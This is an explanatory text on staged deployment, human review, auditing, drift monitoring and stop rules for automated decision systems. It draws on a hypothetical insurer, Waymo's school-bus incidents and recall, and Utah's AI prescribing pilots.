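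The incident that Markey's report cites happened on the morning of 12 January 2026. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). A school bus had stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. An empty Waymo approaching from the opposite direction was the first vehicle to stop. Three other cars passed the bus.

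The Waymo then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car passed, and an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed. There was no crash. When the NTSB published its account in March, it had not determined the cause. NHTSA opened a new inquiry into Waymos and school buses in November, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

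Markey's report raises the possibility that the agent lacked a US licence or that a delay had made the agent's information out of date. The agent's location rules out overseas staffing as the cause and makes a missing licence unlikely. A delay of a fraction of a second also seems unlikely to matter when the bus is parked, though the agent may have had a poor view. The report has better grounds for doubting that cars reject bad advice. Waymo says in its letter that its system refuses unsafe paths, but the road ahead may have been clear, in which case a check for obstacles would not have stopped this car.

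Five human drivers passed the same bus, so the agent's mistake was not unusual. But it shows why asking one person a yes-or-no question is a weak safeguard when one wrong answer is much more harmful than the other. A wrong "no" could have killed a child, while a wrong "yes" would have delayed an empty car for a minute. Waymo could require a second agent to agree before a car that has stopped for a possible school bus moves again.

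### Whether required oversight protects people

Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, thinks that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 such policies and argued that people cannot perform the oversight the policies require. In his view, the policies therefore legitimise flawed systems by making them look safe enough to adopt, and they let the agencies and vendors responsible for a system blame front-line staff for its errors.

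The insurer could misuse its adjusters in this way by answering complaints about wrong refusals with the reply that a person approved every one. If adjusters catch 40% of wrong refusals, their approval gives customers little protection, yet the adjuster's name is on the letter. Green would reverse the burden of proof by requiring an agency to justify using the algorithm at all and to produce evidence that people can oversee it as proposed. The public would then have a say before the agency went ahead.

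Defenders of human review argue that it works when people have enough time, the authority to overrule the system and information that the system lacks. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied staff at a child-abuse hotline who saw a risk score for each call, including some scores that were wrong because of a technical fault. Staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when its score was wrong, even when overruling it required a supervisor's approval. They also heard the caller's account, which was not available to the system.

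*A large language model for complex cardiology care* describes another favourable example, a randomised trial in which general cardiologists used AMIE, Google's medical language model. The cardiologists reported clinically significant invented details in 6.5% of its responses. They usually identified such details, and their assessments contained fewer errors overall with AMIE than without it. The 6.5% excludes any inventions the cardiologists missed, so the trial is weaker evidence about catch rates than an experiment with planted errors.

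These results show that Green's claim about people's abilities is too general. Green's demand for evidence still seems right, because catch rates vary so much between settings that nobody can assume a good one. The insurer should count review as a safeguard only after it has measured how often its own adjusters catch errors.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

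Article 14 sets no minimum catch rate. The Pakistani trial suggests that awareness alone is not enough, so a deployer could do everything on the list and still have reviewers who miss most errors. The article is more concrete about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with exceptions for some police and border uses.

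The duties in Article 14 start on the same postponed dates as the accuracy rules, the first in December 2027. Even then, the insurer may be exempt, because the Act's high-risk list covers systems that assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance but has no entry for settling car or home claims.

### Changing how people review

**Judging first.** An adjuster who judges a case before seeing the system's decision cannot be influenced by it. But *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial of a customised GPT for diagnosis, found no clear benefit from judging first. Clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 9.9 points higher than those with conventional resources, and those who used it as a second opinion scored 6.8 points higher. The difference between the two orders could be due to chance. The trial measured overall accuracy, which usually improves when clinicians are open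 to advice that is mostly right. It therefore does not show which order catches more wrong advice.

The British mammography study gives some reason to expect a benefit from having reviewers decide before they see the AI's output, because the same readers found many more of the missed cancers when they worked without AI. But reviewers would have to stand by their findings after seeing the output. Deciding from scratch also takes longer. If it cost the insurer $5 a claim, doing it for all 2,000 escalated claims would cost more than it saved, so the insurer should reserve it for claims where an error would be expensive.

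**Planted errors.** Airport security software adds images of weapons to some X-rays of luggage, which keeps screeners alert and shows how many weapons they notice. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* examines this approach and describes the effect as particularly stubborn. If the insurer added 100 wrong decisions to the 2,000 escalated claims each day, the share of errors in the queue would rise from 10.5% to about 15%. The extra reviews would cost $200 a day, and the insurer could measure the daily catch rate to within about eight percentage points.

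Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate, because operators would stop trusting it. The insurer can reduce that risk by telling adjusters that some errors are planted and revealing each one after they have decided. It should copy errors from past audits, since invented ones may be easier to spot. Its software must remove every planted error before payment.

**Independent second readings.** If two adjusters each catch 60% of errors and all errors are equally hard, the second finds 60% of what the first missed, and together they catch 84%. They catch fewer if some errors are harder than others. For example, if each catches 90% of the easy half and 30% of the hard half, together they catch 99% and 51%, or 75% overall. For the 2,000 escalated claims, the second reading would catch about 32 more errors, worth about $1,600, but cost $4,000. It would be worth the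 money only where errors are more expensive or the second reader notices different things. The readings are independent only if the second adjuster doesn't see the first one's decision.

Other models can provide a cheaper second reading. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors with AI training judged six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, half of it deliberately wrong. Some of them also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three language models from different families. Those doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested the two cues together, so it cannot show which one helped. The traffic light would help less with errors that all the models tend to make.

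**Evidence instead of a verdict.** Explaining a system's decision does not reliably help reviewers. Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor stated confidence significantly changed how well people and AI performed together, and *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations can sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. A fluent paragraph about why an insurance claim is invalid can persuade the adjuster without making the decision easier to check.

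Showing adjusters the policy clause beside the photograph of the damage would make checking easier. Since people defer more when checking is hard, this should help adjusters catch more errors, but the evidence is indirect and the insurer should test it. The insurer should also give adjusters the whole file, because a system that overlooked a document will leave it out of the evidence it shows.

**Limits on workload.** If an adjuster costs $40 an hour, a $2 review lasts three minutes, and 2,000 reviews a day take 100 hours of work. After a storm, the system might escalate 4,000 claims in a day. The same staff would then have 90 seconds for each claim, when the claims were most unusual. The insurer needs to decide beforehand whether to bring in more adjusters or let customers wait.

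Zoox's letter to Markey describes such a rule for robotaxis. The company monitors how busy its remote staff are and, if necessary, adds staff or makes fewer cars available. Waymo's agents can log out when they are tired, and the system reassigns their tasks. Waymo also scores agents on correctness and handling time. If a company gives much weight to speed, its staff have a reason to answer before they are sure.

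### Measuring the catch rate

The number of decisions that reviewers change is a poor measure of how well they catch errors. If adjusters usually correct 168 escalated claims a day and the number falls to 84, their catch rate may have dropped from 80% to 40%, or the system may have improved and be making half as many errors.

To tell these apart, the insurer can recheck claims that adjusters left unchanged. At an 80% catch rate, 42 errors remain among about 1,830 such claims (2.3%), compared with 126 among about 1,920 (6.6%) at a 40% catch rate. If experienced adjusters decide 1,000 of these claims again from scratch over a week, they should find about 23 errors at an 80% catch rate and 66 at 40%. The rechecks cost $5,000 at $5 each, whereas a catch rate of 40% instead of 80% costs the insurer an extra $4,200 every day.

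The experienced adjusters should also recheck some of the claims that reviewers changed, to see how many of the original decisions were correct. Results by type of error are more useful than a single rate. Reviewers might catch 95% of wrong amounts but only 20% of missing documents. In that case, a simple program that lists the expected documents could help more than another reviewer.

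## Releasing in stages, monitoring and pulling back

When the insurer's system goes live, it has been tested only on a few thousand claims and in a month or so of shadow running. The tests may have missed something, and customers, fraudsters and adjusters will be reacting to the system's decisions for the first time. The insurer can limit the damage by letting the system do little at first and giving it more work only as results come in.

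### Operating domains and fallbacks

The insurer should write down the operating domain before release, using conditions that ordinary software can check. It might cover typed claims in English or Spanish, for less than $5,000, in document formats that have each been tested separately. "Straightforward claims" would not work as a condition, because the AI system itself would have to judge which claims are straightforward.

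A case can also move outside the system's domain partway through. In a Utah pilot run by Legion Health, an AI system renews existing prescriptions. The Utah Department of Commerce says that any sign of suicidal thoughts, mania, severe side effects or pregnancy triggers an immediate review by a clinician.

The system then needs a safe fallback for when it cannot continue. A claim can wait in an adjuster's queue, but a car has to stop somewhere, and a stopped car can also cause harm. School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report* describes a blackout in San Francisco during which hundreds of Waymo robotaxis stalled in intersections and blocked emergency vehicles. In Austin, a police officer responding to a mass shooting had to leave the scene to move a stalled Waymo. Stopping when in doubt is reasonable for one car, but a blackout can stop hundreds at once, so deployers should test the fallback at the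 scale they might need. For the insurer, that means testing for a storm that sends adjusters thousands of claims on the same day.

Within the domain, the system should start with actions that are easy to undo or that can cause only a small, known loss. The insurer could first let it pay claims under $500 and send every refusal to an adjuster. A wrong payment costs the insurer at most $500, but a wrong refusal can harm a customer, and nobody will reverse it if the customer never complains.

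The insurer should also decide in advance what evidence would justify the next step. It might let the system refuse claims alone once adjusters have checked 1,000 of its refusals and found no more than 38 errors, the same limit as in the overall acceptance test. Without a threshold like this, managers will tend to give the system more authority when adjusters are busy and have the least time to notice its mistakes.

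### Utah's acne pilot

On 5 October 2026, the digital health company Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in Utah in which an AI system prescribes acne treatments. Practising medicine normally requires a state licence, so Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy agreed to waive some of the rules. Adult patients fill in a questionnaire and scan their face from five angles. Ten to 15 minutes later, they get a treatment plan and, if appropriate, a prescription. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) describes three stages:

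1. For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently review every prescription and must approve it before it reaches the patient. This stage lasts at least four weeks.
2. For up to 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions itself, and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least once a week. This stage lasts at least eight weeks.
3. From then on, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case that involves an escalation or a side effect.

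To reach the next stage, the system must agree with physicians 95% of the time and cause no serious adverse events, and the state must approve the move in writing. The table gives the 95% upper bound on the true rate of disagreement for two possible results.

| Result | After 100 patients | After 500 patients |
|---|---|---|
| No disagreements | 3% | 0.6% |
| Disagreements in 5% of cases, the most the target allows | 10% | 7% |

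The first row follows from the rule of three. The second shows how much weaker the evidence is when a system only just meets the target. The first stage can still screen out poor systems, since one that physicians disagreed with 10% of the time would have only about a 6% chance of passing.

The condition on serious adverse events can miss rare reactions. If one patient in 1,000 had a serious reaction, there would be a 61% chance of seeing none in 500 patients. The first stage can also be too short to show a treatment's full effect, because it can end after four weeks and acne treatments commonly take two or three months to work fully. Agreement with physicians doesn't prove that a prescription is right, since physicians who review a finished prescription are open to automation bias.

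In the third stage, physicians review only one in ten of the prescriptions that involve no escalation or side effect. Suppose Nolla treats 1,000 patients a month and a physician reviews 100 of them. If the error rate doubled from 2% to 4%, the physician would expect to find four errors instead of two, a difference that chance could easily produce. A fixed percentage is also an odd way to set the sample size, because precision depends on the number of cases reviewed. With 200 patients a month, the physician would review 20, and finding no errors would only show that the rate was below about 14%.

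The short list of treatments makes such thin evidence tolerable. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that the system handles only mild to moderate acne and that Nolla's clinicians handle any medicines that aren't applied to the skin. A badly chosen cream will usually do no worse than irritate the skin, and the patient can stop using it. An error rate of 0.6% may therefore be acceptable for creams, but it would be alarming for blood thinners.

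A short list also gives physicians more evidence about each treatment. If 500 patients were split equally among five creams, physicians would see each cream used 100 times. And ordinary software can block any prescription not on the list, whatever the AI system recommends.

Utah's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) limits Nolla's waiver to the services in its written proposal, and any amendment needs the signatures of all parties. Nolla's terms of service may not disclaim its legal liability for harm that the system's outputs cause. Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, told KSL that the company had tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand and would like to extend the service to patients as young as 13. Teenagers would be a new patient group, so results from adults would not be enough to justify the extension.

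### Utah's renewal pilot and its first results

Utah's pilot with the company Doctronic started months earlier and has published results. Doctronic's AI system renews prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it cannot start or change a treatment or renew a controlled substance. Under the *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), physicians review every renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy. They review every decision after the fact for the next 1,000 patients, then check 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

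The list of drugs is much longer than Nolla's. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* puts it at 191, including blood thinners and a drug for abnormal heart rhythms. Even after all 1,250 patients, physicians would have seen an average of only six or seven patients per drug. The main protection is that a doctor has already chosen the drug and dose for the patient, so the system decides only whether to continue it.

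In the first five months of the AI prescribing pilot, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. The first physician reviewer agreed with 91% of the recommendations. In the other 9%, according to ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot's renewal recommendations*, the physician wanted more information, such as laboratory results. A second physician then reviewed those cases, and in 97% of all recommended renewals at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate.

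The 97% figure is generous because the second physician saw only the cases the first had questioned, so the second review could raise the system's score but never lower it. The choice of measure could also decide whether a system advances. Under Nolla's target of 95% agreement, Doctronic's system would fail on the first physician's judgments alone but pass on the two physicians' combined judgments. Doctronic's agreement lists what to measure at each stage but sets no pass marks.

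A fairer test is whether physicians agree with the system as often as they agree with one another. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides prepared for its medical licensing board, reports that they do. All these results come from a small sample reviewed by Doctronic's own physicians, and the state has started an independent evaluation.

Physicians judged 31% of the escalations too cautious, or about 87 in every 1,000 requests. The state's AI office welcomed this caution in a new system, but Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can tune the system to approve more. If tuning made the system renew these prescriptions automatically, it would probably also renew some that did need escalation, and the agreement rate measured so far would not cover any of those cases. Doctronic should have physicians review the newly approved kinds of case before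 release, as they did at the start.

Fierce Healthcare also reports that in the second phase the company will check 10% of cases, whereas the agreement requires a review of every decision for 1,000 patients. If physicians found no errors, 1,000 reviews would give an upper bound of about 0.3% on the error rate, compared with 3% for 100 reviews.

The pilot has already led the state to remove one drug from the list and tighten the requirements on health records, a subject that the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) had examined in May. About three months after launch, the office's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* said that nobody had reported a serious safety incident. It also said that outside testers who attacked the system had found possible weaknesses, though the office thought the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. The office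 did not yet have robust evidence of benefits, because most of those measurements come in later phases.

*Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, reports that Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law, thinks the pilot has meaningful safeguards. But *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026) reports that other experts, including Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania, want prescribing systems to meet standards as rigorous as those for doctors, who train for years before they get a licence. Staged review is a reasonable way to gather evidence for such a standard, but evidence from 250 or even 1,250 patients will not be enough to meet it for every drug.

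### How many claims to audit

Once the insurer's system is deciding claims alone, the insurer needs to notice if the system gets worse. At the cheapest threshold, the system releases 8,000 claims a day, of which 90 are wrong. If the error rate among released claims doubled from 1.1% to 2.2%, the extra 90 errors would cost $4,500 a day.

Suppose the insurer audits 200 randomly chosen released claims a day and adds up the errors once a week. In 1,400 claims, the auditors should find about 16 errors at the usual rate and about 32 at the doubled rate. The insurer could investigate whenever they find 26 or more. Chance would cause a false alarm about one week in 90, and a full week at the doubled rate would trigger an investigation 86% of the time.

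The same 1,400 audits could take a day or four weeks.

| Released claims audited a day | Time to reveal a doubling | Daily cost of audits | Cost of the extra errors by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 | 1 day | $2,800 | $4,500 |
| 200 | 1 week | $400 | $31,500 |
| 50 | 4 weeks | $100 | $126,000 |

Auditing 200 claims a day instead of 50 costs about $110,000 more a year and saves about $95,000 each time the error rate doubles. The extra auditing is worth the money if the insurer expects slightly more than one doubling a year. Auditing 1,400 a day would be worth it only if the rate doubled more than 30 times a year.

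These figures assume that the auditors find every error. If they notice only 80%, they will find about 13 errors in a normal week and 25 in a bad one, and an alarm set at 26 would miss more than half of the bad weeks. The insurer should base the alarm on the number of errors its auditors usually find.

An audit of released claims doesn't measure errors in the escalated ones, which also depend on the adjusters. The insurer needs a separate sample of escalated claims, which it can also use to measure the catch rate. Nolla's third stage likewise combines a random sample with a review of every escalation.

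### What random audits miss

Random audits are slow to reveal a problem that affects only a small group of cases. When the chain of garages switched to phone photographs, errors on its claims rose from four a day to 40. If the system were as confident as before, it would release all of these errors, but the weekly audit would find only about six more than usual, or 22 in total. The total would have about a one-in-five chance of reaching the alarm level of 26.

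The insurer could detect this change on the first morning by counting document formats, because 200 photographs would arrive when almost none had before. This is a check for input drift, a gradual or sudden change in the cases that reach the system. The insurer can compare the daily share of each format, language, claim type and price range with its share in the test data. It should also track the system's outputs, such as the share of refusals, the average payment and the share of claims escalated.

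Not every change in the inputs causes errors, so an alarm of this kind should lead to a targeted audit. Auditing fifty of the photographed invoices would cost $100 and find about ten errors, when the insurer would expect about one at the old rate.

The correct answer can also change while the inputs look the same. If the insurer's new policies exclude fires started by e-bike batteries, claims for those fires will look as they did before, and a system trained on old claims may keep paying them. Only somebody who knows about the new rule can anticipate this, so the staff who write policies should tell the team that runs the system before they change any wording.

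Some errors are discovered only later, when a customer appeals or an investigator uncovers a fraud. The insurer should count these by the date of the original decision. If wrong refusals take two months on average to discover, a low count for last month is very weak evidence that few were made, and a chart by date of discovery will show a new fault two months late.

The override rate, the share of escalated decisions that adjusters change, is available daily. A sudden shift in it is a reason to look closer, and planted errors can help show whether the adjusters or the system caused the shift.

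Near misses, errors that could have done damage but did not, give earlier warning than harm does because they are more common. An example is an email with the wrong customer's records that the software blocked. If one such email in 50 would get past the block, the insurer can expect about 50 warnings for every breach, but only if it records the blocked emails. Waymo's entries into closed lanes were also near misses. Waymo says none caused a collision, but they led the California DMV to order the company's cars off the state's freeways in November 2026.

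### The school-bus recall

Waymo's trouble with school buses shows how hard it can be to confirm that a fix has worked. American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In Austin, school officials repeatedly recorded Waymo cars breaking this rule.

*Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus* (Wilson, 2026) reports that Waymo updated the software across its fleet in November 2025. In December it recalled 3,067 cars, with that update as the remedy. The school bus violations continued. School Bus Fleet counts at least 19 in Austin in total, and a television station in Atlanta found at least six there. Published accounts differ on how many of the Austin violations came after the update. Nobody can judge a repair properly without knowing how many violations followed it, so every incident record should include the software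 version.

At least one later violation had a different cause, the remote agent's wrong answer in January 2026. An update to the driving software could work perfectly and still not prevent this kind of error. Waymo needed to test the car and the agents together, because the danger to children comes from their combined behaviour.

Austin's school district asked Waymo to keep its cars away from schools while children were getting on and off buses. The restriction would have narrowed the operating domain for a few hours on school days while Waymo gathered evidence about the repair. Waymo refused, although it chose to restrict freeway driving in April and May 2026, after cars entered closed lanes. The district's request seems reasonable, because the restriction would have inconvenienced some passengers but the possible harm was a child's death, and Waymo already knew that its first remedy had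 not ended the violations.

Chen (2026) reported on 9 November, in *NHTSA Investigates If Waymo Robotaxis Are Still Running School Bus Stop Signs*, that the regulator was investigating whether the recall had worked. NHTSA uses this type of investigation, called a recall query, to decide whether a manufacturer's remedy is adequate. According to Wilson, it could lead to more software changes, a wider recall or limits on where the cars may drive.

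Waymo replied that it had received no citations for passing school buses since March 2026. This is only weak evidence of improvement, because a citation requires somebody to record the violation and an official to act on it, and most school buses do not run in summer. Opening a query doesn't prove that the remedy failed either. School Bus Fleet cites a survey estimate of about 39.3 million illegal passes by all drivers in a year, so Waymo's cars may well do better than people. To find out, one would need to know how many stopped buses the cars encountered.

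### Checking that a repair worked

That many encounters make it possible to test a repair on the slice that failed. Suppose a fleet used to pass one in 200 stopped buses illegally. By the rule of three, 600 encounters in a row without a violation would be good evidence that an update had lowered the rate. If the fleet met 100 stopped buses a day, this would take six school days. Showing that the rate was below one in 2,000 would take 6,000 such encounters, or 60 school days.

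The encounters also have to include the conditions in which the fault arose. The recalled cars had stopped and then set off again too early, so a test that ended when the car stopped would have missed the fault. On a closed track, engineers can stage the rarer versions, such as a bus facing the car across several lanes, a bus half hidden by a lorry, or a remote agent who gives the wrong answer.

A repair can also cause new faults. A car that has become more cautious around buses might brake hard for every parked bus and risk being hit from behind. If an update raised the insurer's success rate on handwritten estimates from 60% to 90%, it would prevent 60 errors a day. But if the same update lowered the success rate on the other 9,800 daily claims by 0.6 percentage points, it would add about 59 errors.

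If the insurer tested this update only on handwritten estimates, it would look like a great success. The insurer should therefore compare the old and new versions on a full day's claims, as it compared the system with the clerks in the shadow run. If the new version passes, the insurer can give it 5% of live claims for a week before giving it the rest.

### Change control plans

Developers also update models for reasons other than repairs, and a regulator cannot repeat a full review every time a model is retrained. In the United States, a company normally has to apply to the FDA before making a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. Congress created an alternative in December 2022, the predetermined change control plan, and the FDA published final guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024.

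The company submits the plan together with the device. It has three parts:

- a description of the changes the company intends to make
- a protocol for making and testing them, which covers the data, the retraining, the results a new version must achieve and the way users will receive it
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together

Once the FDA has authorised the device and its plan, the company can make the listed changes without a new application, as long as it follows the protocol. If a new version fails the tests, the company cannot release it under the plan.

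The maker of a system that screens photographs of the retina might plan to support a second type of camera. The protocol could require a sensitivity of at least 85% and a specificity of at least 82.5% on new photographs from that camera, with separate minimums for each group of patients. Detecting a different eye disease would need a new application, because planned changes generally have to stay within the device's intended use.

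These plans suit improvements that a company can foresee, but are less useful for urgent repairs of unexpected faults. Their value also depends on how strict the tests are. Suppose a protocol allows each version to be one percentage point less accurate than the one before. After five updates, accuracy could fall from 90% to 85% without breaking the rule. Comparing every version with the original prevents this. The company also needs fresh test cases for each version.

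Such a plan could fill a gap in Doctronic's agreement. The company's proposal includes regular updates and the use of clinical outcomes in training, but its stages of review depend on the number of patients, not the software version. An update after the 1,250th patient would therefore receive only the lightest level of review. The insurer can avoid this problem by requiring its supplier to announce every update, keep the old version available, and wait for the insurer's own tests before switching.

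The same approach might settle part of Waymo's dispute with its regulator. According to Wilson, Waymo argues that recall procedures do not suit software that improves continually, while NHTSA insists that a remedy must be shown to remove the risk. If they had agreed in advance how many bus encounters an updated car must handle and how many violations would count as failure, Waymo could have updated its cars quickly and NHTSA would have known by early 2026 whether the remedy worked.

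### Stop rules

A stop rule states who may narrow or halt the system, what triggers the decision, and what happens to the cases in the meantime. The insurer's rules might look like this.

| Trigger | Who acts | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 26 or more errors in a week's audit | Claims manager, the same day | Escalate twice as many claims until the cause is known |
| More than 20 claims a day in an untested format | Software, automatically | Send those claims to adjusters |
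| One customer's records sent to another | Anyone on duty | Stop all automatic letters |
| Catch rate below 38% | Head of claims review | Restrict the system to small payments |
| Unannounced change by the supplier | Software, automatically | Return to the previous version |

Most of these rules narrow what the system does instead of halting it. People hesitate to stop a whole operation because of a doubt about one part of it, so they are more likely to act in time if they can take a smaller step immediately. Stopping should also be easier than restarting. An adjuster who halts the letters for an hour by mistake does little harm, and the insurer should not punish anyone for it.

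A complete halt requires a process that can take over. If an adjuster takes seven and a half minutes to decide a claim from scratch, 10,000 claims a day take 1,250 hours. The adjusters who review escalated claims together work 100 hours a day, enough for 800 claims. The backlog would grow by 9,200 claims a day, and under that pressure managers would probably switch the system back on before anyone had found the fault. The insurer therefore needs an older version that it can restore within minutes, an order of priority for urgent claims, and an agreement with former clerks or an outside firm for longer stoppages. It should also rehearse the switch, because adjusters who only review decisions will get slower at making them.

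On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter calling for the immediate suspension of the state's renewal pilot. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing refused the next day in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), because a physician was still reviewing every renewal before it reached a pharmacy. The board only advises the division. The state's AI office can modify the pilot, and under the agreement either the office or Doctronic may end it at any time for any reason.

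The refusal was defensible while physicians approved every renewal, but that argument will not apply in the second phase, when patients receive their medicine before the review. By then, the state should have published the results that would make it stop the pilot, such as a rate of agreement below a set minimum or a single serious injury. An unlimited power to cancel is useful in an emergency, but without a stated trigger, officials who have publicly supported a pilot have to decide under pressure whether it has failed.

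The rules for restarting should be as definite as those for stopping. Before restarting the system, the insurer should require an explanation of the fault, a passed test on new claims from the affected group, and a comparison with the old version on ordinary claims. The system should then return to an earlier stage. If it was refusing claims without human review when it failed, it can restart by paying small claims while adjusters check its next 1,000 refusals.
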